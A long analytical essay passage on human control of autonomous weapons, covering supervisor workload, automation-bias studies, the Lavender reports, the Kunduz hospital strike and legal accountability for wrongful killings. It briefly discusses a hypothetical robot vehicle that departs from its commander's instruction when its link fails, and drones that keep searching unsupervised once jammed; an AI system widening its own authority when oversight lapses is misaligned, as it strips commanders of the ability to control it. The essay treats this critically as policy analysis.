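A cap on the number of attacks is useful because every copy of a weapon has the same faults. If the software mistakes milk tankers for fuel trucks, 30 munitions may hit 30 milk tankers. If a person must check the results after three attacks, the munitions hit at most three tankers before someone can catch the mistake. The drawback is that when the software is right, the other 27 fuel trucks drive on while someone checks the first three.

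Training requires instructors and takes months, though it doesn't slow an attack. Operators have to learn how the weapon fails as well as how to use it, and an army that trains them properly cannot quickly replace the operators it loses.

### During the mission

A supervisor in the loop must approve each attack, while one on the loop can only veto it. The two arrangements are hard to tell apart when little is happening. But if the supervisor is overloaded or loses the link, a weapon that needs her approval loses its chance to attack, while one she can only veto will attack a target that nobody has considered. Requiring approval also slows attacks. A veto makes sense for the Phalanx because the gun fires at missiles, but it is much harder to justify for a weapon that searches a town.

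An operator can recall a weapon only if the link works, the weapon can break off its attack, and it has enough energy left to go somewhere else. The tank-hunting munition that Horowitz described to Schneider can't be recalled after launch. A drone that must save enough battery to fly home can go only about half as far as one that doesn't. If it sends video to a supervisor, the enemy can use the signal to locate it.

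Designers also have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses its link. It can land, fly home, circle until the link returns, finish an attack on a target that a person has already marked, or keep searching for new targets. Landing and flying home are the safest for civilians, but they let the enemy defeat a fleet of drones with one jammer. Finishing a marked attack keeps most of the military value and gives up fairly little control, because a person chose the target seconds earlier. If the weapon keeps searching, it becomes unsupervised, and the enemy can choose when that happens by jamming the link. An army that chooses this setting for a front where it expects jamming should not call the weapon supervised.

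### Twelve seconds per decision

Supervision also takes attention. Suppose one person supervises 50 weapons, and each needs a decision from her every ten minutes. She then has 12 seconds per decision, with no breaks. If reviewing a decision properly takes 30 seconds, she can do so for only 20 of the 50. In general, if *N* weapons each need a decision every *T* seconds, the supervisor has *T*/*N* seconds for each one.

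| Weapons per supervisor | Seconds per decision | Decisions that can get a 30-second look |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | All |
| 20 | 30 | All, with no time to spare |
| 50 | 12 | 40% |
| 200 | 3 | 10% |

The table makes supervision look easier than it is because its figures are based on decisions arriving evenly. If they arrive at random, the supervisor of 50 weapons has a 63 per cent chance of receiving another decision during the 12 seconds she spends on each one. In battle, decisions will probably cluster even more, since several weapons may find the same column at once.

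The time a supervisor needs to make a decision depends on the target. Twelve seconds is plenty for recognising a tank in an empty field, but an hour may be too short to establish whether an armed man at a grain store is a fighter if the supervisor has only the video the software has already analysed. An army that wants one person to supervise 50 weapons should therefore assign those weapons targets that are easy to check.

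Armies are already replacing people with software in the work that comes before a strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the larger staff's work was searching and sorting, which software does well. But some of them would also have noticed when something looked wrong, and a cell of 20 has far fewer people to do that.

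### After the attack

Recording an attack can't save the people it kills, but it can protect others later. A useful record includes the sensor image, confidence score, software version, limits in force and operator's actions. Keeping this record is harder for a munition than for an aircraft because the munition destroys itself. It has to transmit the record before impact, which jamming may prevent, or store it in a recorder that survives, which adds weight and may give the enemy a copy of the target profile.

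Analysts then have to read the records and compare them with what the weapon hit. This takes them away from finding new targets, so a busy army will probably review only a sample. It should choose the sample at random, because commanders have little reason to volunteer their worst strikes.

Withdrawal weakens an army more than any other control does. If the records show that a software version attacks milk tankers, the army has to stop using every weapon that runs it, possibly in the middle of an offensive. Officers will find reasons to wait, but the decision is easier if they have agreed beforehand on a figure that triggers withdrawal, such as two civilian vehicles among the last 50 objects attacked.

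### What makes control meaningful

According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They say the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and users need accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the outcome they want. People must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Like the controls described above, these requirements apply before, during and after an attack. Officials can fairly easily turn the list into requirements for a weapon, but it doesn't specify how predictable the weapon must be.

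In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, asked what makes a person responsible for what a machine does. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu summarise it, a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons for and against acting and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for systems of people and machines.

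The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A commander's reason for holding fire may be that children are near the target. If a school bus pulls up and the weapon strikes anyway, the system has failed to track her reason, even if an operator had a hand on the stop button throughout.

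The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. A conscript who approves strikes after a 20-minute briefing doesn't meet this condition, and it remains unmet if nobody above him understands the software either.

This account explains why having a person at a screen is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An unsupervised munition can satisfy both conditions over an empty stretch of sea, because little could happen there that would give its user a reason to stop. Tracking is much harder over a town, where the weapon would have to respond to surrender, civilian status and changes in military advantage. Current software cannot do this reliably, so people would have to respond to these things themselves during the mission.

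Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argued in 2019 that the debate pays too much attention to the last person to act before a strike. Armed forces spread control over a long process in which analysts propose a target, lawyers review it, planners choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm, and a commander approves the strike. A pilot who then drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud cannot see the target and has hardly any control over whom the bomb kills, but the attack as a whole may still be under close control.

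Ekelhof's description helps correct the idea that human control depends on a person pressing a button, but it is less reassuring about autonomous weapons. Somebody examined the building in the bombing example, but if a weapon finds its own target after launch, nobody has examined that target, however many people took part. Spreading control also lets each person assume that another has checked. The lawyer may trust the analyst's identification while the analyst expects the lawyer to catch mistakes.

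Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control". They argue that direct control gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy and fails when the enemy jams the communications link. Their model is mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. Kate Devitt had used the same term in 2023 for a different idea, in which commanders write instructions in advance for specified situations, as patients do for their medical care.

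Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, of any change that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to message the commander but fails, and it takes the detour anyway because his broader purpose was to save the soldier. He approves the decision when he learns of it.

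That behaviour is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon, because the vehicle gained authority when its commander lost contact with it. A munition that behaved the same way would search beyond its assigned area when jamming cut the link, on the ground that the commander wanted the launchers destroyed. Mission command works among soldiers partly because of mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that this principle doesn't carry over to machines. Their proposal can still work for weapons if losing the link never widens what a weapon may do. Under that rule, though, "command" amounts to the limits set before launch and has the same blind spots as those limits.

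### Patriot and Vincennes

All four accounts assume that people use the control they have. In two accidents in 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen on the Patriot crews' own side. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They write that the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped an automated aid's error go uncorrected.

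Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, only partly explains the Patriot cases that people often cite as examples of it. A crew that follows its unit's practice of leaving the automatic settings on is doing what the organisation expects, so teaching the crew about automation bias would do little good unless the practice also changed.

People with real control over a weapon can also make fatal mistakes by overruling the machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it.

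### Experiments with aircraft silhouettes

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, each giving them seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

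Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge corrects this.

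However, the experiment is better evidence about who listens to AI than about who listens too much, because changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly a well-tested one.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also at most 25 and had attended university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the public, but these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the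 researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets changed to a wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable if the label is true, but an army will describe every system it fields as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Soldiers may therefore supervise a targeting system less well as its accuracy improves.

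The cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably inflated. They report 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, roughly the totals they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice. If so, the 45 per cent includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

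The difference between the groups is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and got 77 per cent of their practice answers correct, against the public's 52 per cent. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for every difference between cadets and students. Ten rounds on a computer are also weak evidence of how operators perform in the sixth hour of a night shift. And the test could not detect when people wrongly failed to act because the system raised no alarm.

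Evidence from outside the military supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. People apparently check a machine fairly well if they know the subject and have a reason to care about the answer. An analyst whose superiors want more targets may know the subject but still have strong reasons to agree with the machine.

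### Lavender

The best-known account of such analysts concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the Lavender system in the magazines +972 and Local Call, based on testimony from six intelligence officers. Because Lavender is a decision-support system, a person approved each strike, and formally there was always a human in the loop. The Guardian, which also received the testimony, reported that the system had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

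Before the war, the army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had shown that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report. Early in the war, it gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes a source who said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes an officer who handled dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human". Another officer preferred the statistical system to a grieving soldier because "the machine did it coldly", a view close to Arkin's argument for machines without anger.

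According to Ynetnews, the officers also said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after it was found to be 90 per cent accurate on a random sample. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man with no link to Hamas. The confirmation would therefore miss most of the likely errors, even if it took much longer than 20 seconds.

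The Israeli military denies much of this. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its reply to the Guardian, which described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

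The evidence for the well-known 20-second figure is limited. All the testimony comes from one journalist's anonymous interviews, and the two quotations mentioning 20 seconds may come from the same officer. The testimony describes how some people worked at one stage of the war, and nobody has published records showing how common this was. RUSI, a London defence think tank, concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot verify the claims without full access to the systems.

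The military's reply doesn't settle the matter either. A database that combines phone records and other intelligence can still produce a list of suspects, whatever its owner calls it, and the important question is what an officer did before approving a strike. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer would shift the fault from analysts to commanders. If commanders knowingly accepted a list with one wrong name in ten, the analysts were following a policy, and better training against automation bias would not have changed the result.

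The pace of the war alone did not rule out careful review. Israel hit more than 3,500 sites in roughly the first two weeks of December 2023 with help from another system, the Gospel, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). At about 250 sites a day, 25 people working ten hours each could have spent an hour on every site. Reviewing 37,000 names for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. That would be a heavy burden for an intelligence service at war, but a possible one, so if the 20-second reviews were typical, somebody decided that longer reviews were not worth the time.

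More time would have helped the analysts only if they had better information than the machine. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on approximations and faulty data. An analyst who checks a name against the same faulty data will usually confirm the machine's mistake.

### When approval is a real check

A person's approval is a real check if she has enough time, can see something the software did not use, can refuse without being punished, and can stop the attack by refusing. Her approval is a formality if she sees only the software's output, or if her superiors count the targets she approves. One of the officers in the Ynetnews account recalled constant pressure to provide more targets, and an analyst under that pressure needs some courage to reject one.

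Armies can test whether human control is real by measuring how much more often a reviewer rejects wrong targets than right ones. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong targets and 45 of the right ones, so 20 of the 875 she approves are wrong, about 2 per cent. Another rejects every tenth target without looking. He rejects 10 wrong targets and 90 right ones, and 10 per cent of those he approves are still wrong. The two reviewers reject similar numbers of targets, 125 and 100, so an army that publishes only its rejection rate has not shown that its reviewers can tell wrong targets from right ones.

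An army can find out which kind of reviewer it has by planting errors. Airport security already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A military version would mix known civilian objects into the proposed targets, in exercises or on a system that blocks any strike on them. If reviewers catch 29 planted errors in a row, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 50 weapons per supervisor would show the workload at which people stop catching mistakes, and that workload should be the limit in battle.

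Tests during exercises won't reveal how reviewers behave under pressure from commanders, so the army also needs records from real operations. These should show how long each review took, what information the reviewer opened, how often she refused, whether the refusal stopped the attack, and what investigators later found at the site. Such records would resolve most of the dispute about Lavender.

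## Who answers for an unlawful killing?

Good records can show how an attack went wrong, but people still have to decide who should answer for it. Suppose an army approves a drone, after a legal review and 3,000 test flights, that searches for mortar teams and attacks them without anyone authorizing each strike. A captain relies on a two-day-old report that the villagers have fled a valley and orders a corporal to launch one of the drones there. Some villagers have come back for the harvest. At dawn, five farmers walk along a ditch carrying hoes and an irrigation pipe. The software classifies the pipe as a mortar barrel, and the drone kills four of the farmers.

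Nobody involved meant to kill a farmer, and each can say that someone else was responsible. The corporal obeyed an order that looked lawful, and the captain used an approved weapon. The engineer who trained the software never saw the valley. The manufacturer delivered what the contract specified, and the government carried out its legal review.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible, although someone would normally have to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harms caused by machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

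1. It is fair to blame someone for a killing only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. If a weapon learns its behaviour from data, the people who build and use it do not control its particular choices and cannot foresee them.
3. It makes no sense to blame or punish the weapon, which cannot suffer.
4. Therefore some killings will occur for which it is fair to blame nobody.

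Sparrow added that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He had in mind machines that act for reasons of their own, somewhat as soldiers do. The second premise is weaker for a drone that misidentifies a pipe. The engineer could not foresee that it would attack these farmers, but anyone who had tested it properly would know that it sometimes mistakes long objects for mortars.

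In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame or punishment for the farmers' deaths. There is a gap in moral accountability if the captain cannot explain to the widows, or to herself, why the drone attacked, and a gap in public accountability if the defence minister cannot explain it to parliament. A gap in active responsibility arises before the launch if the engineer assumes that officers will check the valley, the officers assume that the tests covered farm tools, and nobody feels obliged to prevent the mistake. These gaps need different remedies, because convicting the captain would not explain the attack to the widows, and a thorough investigation might explain it fully but find nobody to blame.

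### Blame for the launch

Many philosophers reply that launching an unpredictable weapon is itself culpable. The captain is reckless if she has no idea how often the drone makes mistakes over farmland. If she knows that it picks a wrong target once in 200 flights, she has chosen to run that risk, and others can judge whether it was worth running. This removes most of the responsibility gap, but some of it remains when a careful captain launches a well-tested drone with good reason to think the valley empty. She resembles a gunner whose shell has a hidden defect, and few people think that someone must go to prison for that.

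However, the reply only supports blaming the captain for taking a risk, not for the four deaths. Another captain who launched the same drone just as carelessly over a valley that really was empty would have taken the same risk, and armies seldom punish officers for harm that did not happen.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed instead that a senior person accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of holding the post. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a related idea with the example of an AI secretary that handles a researcher's mail. The person who sets the program's task must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. On this view, the general who approved the drone would owe the widows an explanation and have to change the rules for using it.

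This arrangement deals with moral accountability but not culpability. A general does not become guilty by signing a form, just as an innocent man does not become guilty by volunteering to serve someone else's sentence. The arrangement also depends on choosing a signer who can refuse the weapon, since otherwise an army could get a junior officer to sign.

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to have proved that some gaps in responsibility cannot be closed. In their mathematical model, a fair scheme holds agents responsible only for outcomes they helped to cause, and never beyond what they could foresee. It must also give at least one agent a real share of responsibility and leave no share unassigned. No scheme that assigns responsibility to individual agents can meet all four conditions when the machines are autonomous enough and people and machines influence each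 other in a loop.

The result does not apply to a drone that never reports back after launch, because the drone forms no such loop with the captain during its mission. A court can also avoid the result by dropping the limit on foreseeability, as Baum and colleagues do when they hold people responsible without fault.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Human organisations already commit killings for which nobody seems fully to blame. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead. The crew had meant to attack a Taliban-held government building a few hundred metres away.

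US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The gunship had taken off early, before the crew received a full briefing or a list of protected sites, and its data link had failed. The crew moved away from their planned position because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. When they entered the target's coordinates, their sights pointed at an empty field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. MSF had given American forces the hospital's location days earlier, and its staff telephoned them during the attack.

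The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The United States offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside money to rebuild the hospital. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, which needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments. The inquiry never took place.

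A fair comparison therefore sets the drone against this outcome rather than an ideal in which a court convicts someone for every wrongful death. The drone would do no worse than the gunship on criminal punishment, but it might do worse on explanation. The investigators at Kunduz could ask the crew why they had mistaken the hospital for the other building, and the answers revealed faults in briefing and communication that the military could correct. If an army cannot explain why its software chose a pipe, it can tell the families less and will find fewer faults to correct.

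### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Votel's reasoning follows from how international law defines war crimes. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. She has knowledge if she is aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

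The corporal can simply argue that she thought she was sending a drone against a mortar team. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent. The captain can say the same, so a prosecutor would need to show that she accepted the risk of killing civilians.

Legal authorities disagree about whether that would be enough for a conviction. Crootof's (2016) article on autonomous weapons, *War Torts*, treats war crimes as acts committed intentionally or recklessly. It relies partly on judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and on an ICRC commentary that defines recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Judges at the ICC have interpreted Article 30 more strictly. In 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, they held that the article does not cover recklessness.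 In 2014, the appeal judges in another Congolese case required virtual certainty that the result would follow.

The difference could decide the captain's case. Suppose a tester had told her that one drone in ten attacks a civilian when it searches farmland, and she launched it anyway. On the broader reading she was reckless and a court could convict her, but on the ICC's reading it would probably acquit her, because a one-in-ten chance is far from virtual certainty.

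If a commander launches 200 drones and each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking a civilian, at least one will almost certainly do so. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer would reply that anyone who orders a long bombardment of a town knows the same, and that the legal test for such attacks is whether the expected harm is excessive. No court seems to have decided whether knowing an error rate amounts to knowing that a crime will occur.

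### Commanders and machine subordinates

Command responsibility seems to avoid the problem of intent, because a superior can be criminally liable even if she did not want her subordinates to commit crimes. She is liable if she had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish those crimes.

Crootof explains that the doctrine fits badly when the subordinate is a machine. It presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone that cannot act wilfully cannot commit one. Effective control normally includes the power to punish, which is meaningless for a drone, and the captain may have no chance to stop an attack that takes half a second. To be liable, she must also have had some warning. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgment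 on Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, in which the judges rejected negligence as a basis for liability and held that knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough. The Rome Statute has a broader test for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known", but it still requires a subordinate's crime.

The problem of warning may be easier to solve than the others. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked, in a passage Crootof quotes, whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot of that model. For soldiers the answer would be no, because one man's crime is little evidence of how a stranger in another unit will act. But copies of a drone run the same software, so if one unit's drone attacked men carrying fence posts, a captain in another unit who received a report of the attack would have a serious warning about her own.

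Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued in 2014 that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is responsible more directly than one whose soldiers commit crimes. This describes the captain's position better. She used a weapon, so her responsibility depends on what she knew when she ordered the launch, as an artillery officer's would. Command responsibility remains useful for judging her responsibility for what the people around her do. If the corporal had deliberately switched off the drone's area limit to kill villagers, and the captain had found out and done nothing, the doctrine would apply as usual.

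Some lawyers would go further and make negligence a crime. Geoffrey Corn, an American military lawyer, suggested "procurement responsibility", which would hold the officials who buy a weapon responsible for failures that a proper review would have foreseen. In the farmers' case, those officials would include whoever approved 3,000 test flights that involved no farm tools.

Crootof rejects negligence as a basis for criminal liability for war crimes. Lethal accidents are common in war, so she fears that every commander would become a criminal and that prosecutors would choose cases for political reasons. The first fear seems exaggerated. By her own account, American military law already punishes some negligent killing, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. Most commanders in these countries are not criminals. The fear about selective prosecution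 is more serious. After Kunduz, the American military chose not to prosecute anyone despite detailed findings of human error.

Campaigners instead propose human control as the remedy. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the CCW's expert group, argues that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. Control makes it easier to find out who made which decision. But as Crootof points out, a well-tested weapon may still kill civilians after a trained operator makes an informed decision to use it. An investigator could then identify the operator without being able to show that the operator had committed a crime.

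### The nearest operator

If prosecutors can't build a case against senior people, the corporal may take the blame instead. M. C. Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this risk in a 2019 article on what she calls the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

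One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. In Crootof's summary, the stall alarm was silent while the stall was at its worst and sounded each time the pilot took the right action, signaling that he was making a mistake. In a later case that is even closer to the drone, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

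An army could treat the corporal the same way if it had given her a stop button and a video feed she could not realistically follow. It would have a strong motive to do so, because blaming a corporal for carelessness is much easier than withdrawing a fleet of drones. To guard against this, investigators could show the same video to other trained operators under the same workload. If most of them also missed the farmers, the fault lies with whoever designed the job. If nearly all of them pressed the button, the corporal bears some of the blame.

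### The engineer and the manufacturer

Prosecutors would have an even weaker case against the engineer. She did not intend the killing, and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, which may have begun years after she finished her work. She also wrote only part of a large program that nobody on her team fully understood. The case would be stronger if she had seen the software target people carrying tools during tests and had hidden the results.

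The farmers' families would have a better chance with a civil claim against the manufacturer, because they would not have to prove criminal intent. They could argue that software that mistakes a pipe for a mortar is defective, or that the company failed to warn the army that it could make this mistake. Human Rights Watch lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles to such claims.

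These obstacles can be high in American law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Four years later, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The families had sued both the United States and companies that built the ship's combat system, and the court held that the law did not permit such claims arising from combat.

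The supplier's defence does have one useful effect. A company keeps its protection only if it discloses known dangers, so it has a reason to tell the army that the drone confuses pipes with mortars. If the company does, the army can no longer say that it had no warning.

### The state

The state is the easiest of the five to connect to the killing. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues explain that it therefore does not matter who or what carried out the attack. A claimant need not prove that the state closely controlled the drone, a test that applies to armed groups outside the state.

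Showing that the state broke the law is harder. The farmers were civilians, but many lawyers think that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the rule of distinction. The best claim would probably be that the state took too few precautions. If the captain had a surveillance drone but relied on a two-day-old report, the state failed to do what was feasible to verify the target, even if she committed no crime. If she did everything feasible, the killing may have been lawful and the state may owe the families nothing.

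The families would also struggle to find a court to hear their claim. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that a state is immune from civil claims in another country's courts over what its armed forces did there during an armed conflict. The farmers' own government could bring a case before the International Court, but only if both states accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought such a case over the airliner. The United States settled it in 1996, nearly eight years after the attack, and paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

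### War torts

Crootof proposes that states pay without proof that anyone was guilty. A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone through careless driving, for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof defines war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law (IHL) that make the state responsible, whether or not an individual has committed a war crime. She also argues for strict liability, under which the state would have to pay even if it had not been careless.

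Crootof bases her argument on the difference between criminal law and tort law. Criminal law tries to stop conduct altogether and punishes people for moral guilt. Tort law allows some dangerous activities because they are useful, but makes those who carry them out pay for the harm, which gives them a reason to be careful. Crootof compares autonomous weapons with the factories and railways of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents led courts to develop modern tort law. The two kinds of liability can overlap, so a captain who deliberately sent the drone against the farmers would still face a criminal trial.

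The 2016 proposal may not help the farmers' families, because it applies only to violations of IHL. If the captain took every feasible precaution, the state could argue that there was no violation and that it owed nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same title, extends the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians, with any kind of weapon. The families would then need to show only that the army's drone had killed four civilians. This version is better for victims, but governments would find it harder to accept because they would also have to pay for civilian deaths in lawful bombing.

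The care such a system encourages depends on what the government must pay for each death. Suppose that retraining the drone's software costs $2 million and would prevent 50 deaths. At $6,000 per death, the amount paid after Kunduz, compensation for all 50 would total $300,000, so the government would save money by not retraining the software. At $300,000 per death, the amount the United States agreed to pay for each wage earner killed on the Iranian airliner, compensation would total $15 million, and retraining would be much cheaper.

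A rich state might pay even the higher price and carry on, which is a good reason to keep criminal law for reckless and deliberate killing. States would also have to agree on a court or fund to decide claims, and those with the most drones have the least reason to agree. Still, the farmers' families would get compensation without having to prove fault, which neither a criminal trial nor the present law of state responsibility reliably provides.

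### Could the drone be a combatant?

Another approach would be to hold the drone itself responsible. In a 2018 article on the limits of analogy, Crootof compared autonomous weapons with four things the law already deals with and found that none of the comparisons works.

| If the drone were like | Who would answer for the farmers | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | The people who launched and approved it | A rifle does not select its target |
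| A combatant | The drone, and a commander who failed to control it | The drone has no will and cannot suffer punishment |
| A child soldier | The adults who sent it to fight | The law also protects the child, and a drone needs no protection |
| An animal | Its handler or owner | Nobody designed the animal's instincts |

The weapon comparison is the most accurate for existing drones, and it keeps attention on people. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, took the same approach and gave machines no obligations. The animal comparison is somewhat useful for compensation, because many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries without proof of carelessness.

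Making the drone a combatant would have strange results. Combatants may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, become prisoners of war if captured, and may not be attacked once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An enemy who shot down the drone might have to repair it and keep it until the end of the war. Under the law, armed forces are also expected to have a disciplinary system that enforces IHL, which assumes that their members can understand an order and fear the consequences of disobeying it.

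Punishing the drone would achieve little. Deleting its software would not satisfy the victims' families' wish to see a guilty person suffer, and it would not deter other drones. Deleting every copy could prevent further killings, but the army can withdraw faulty software without a trial.

The change would matter more for the captain and the manufacturer than for the drone. If the drone could commit a crime, the captain could be liable for failing to prevent or punish it, so command responsibility would apply again. The manufacturer would probably benefit. A school that trained a soldier is not normally liable for his war crimes, and the manufacturer could claim that the drone, like the soldier, had made its own choice. As long as the drone is equipment, the manufacturer needs a special immunity to avoid liability.

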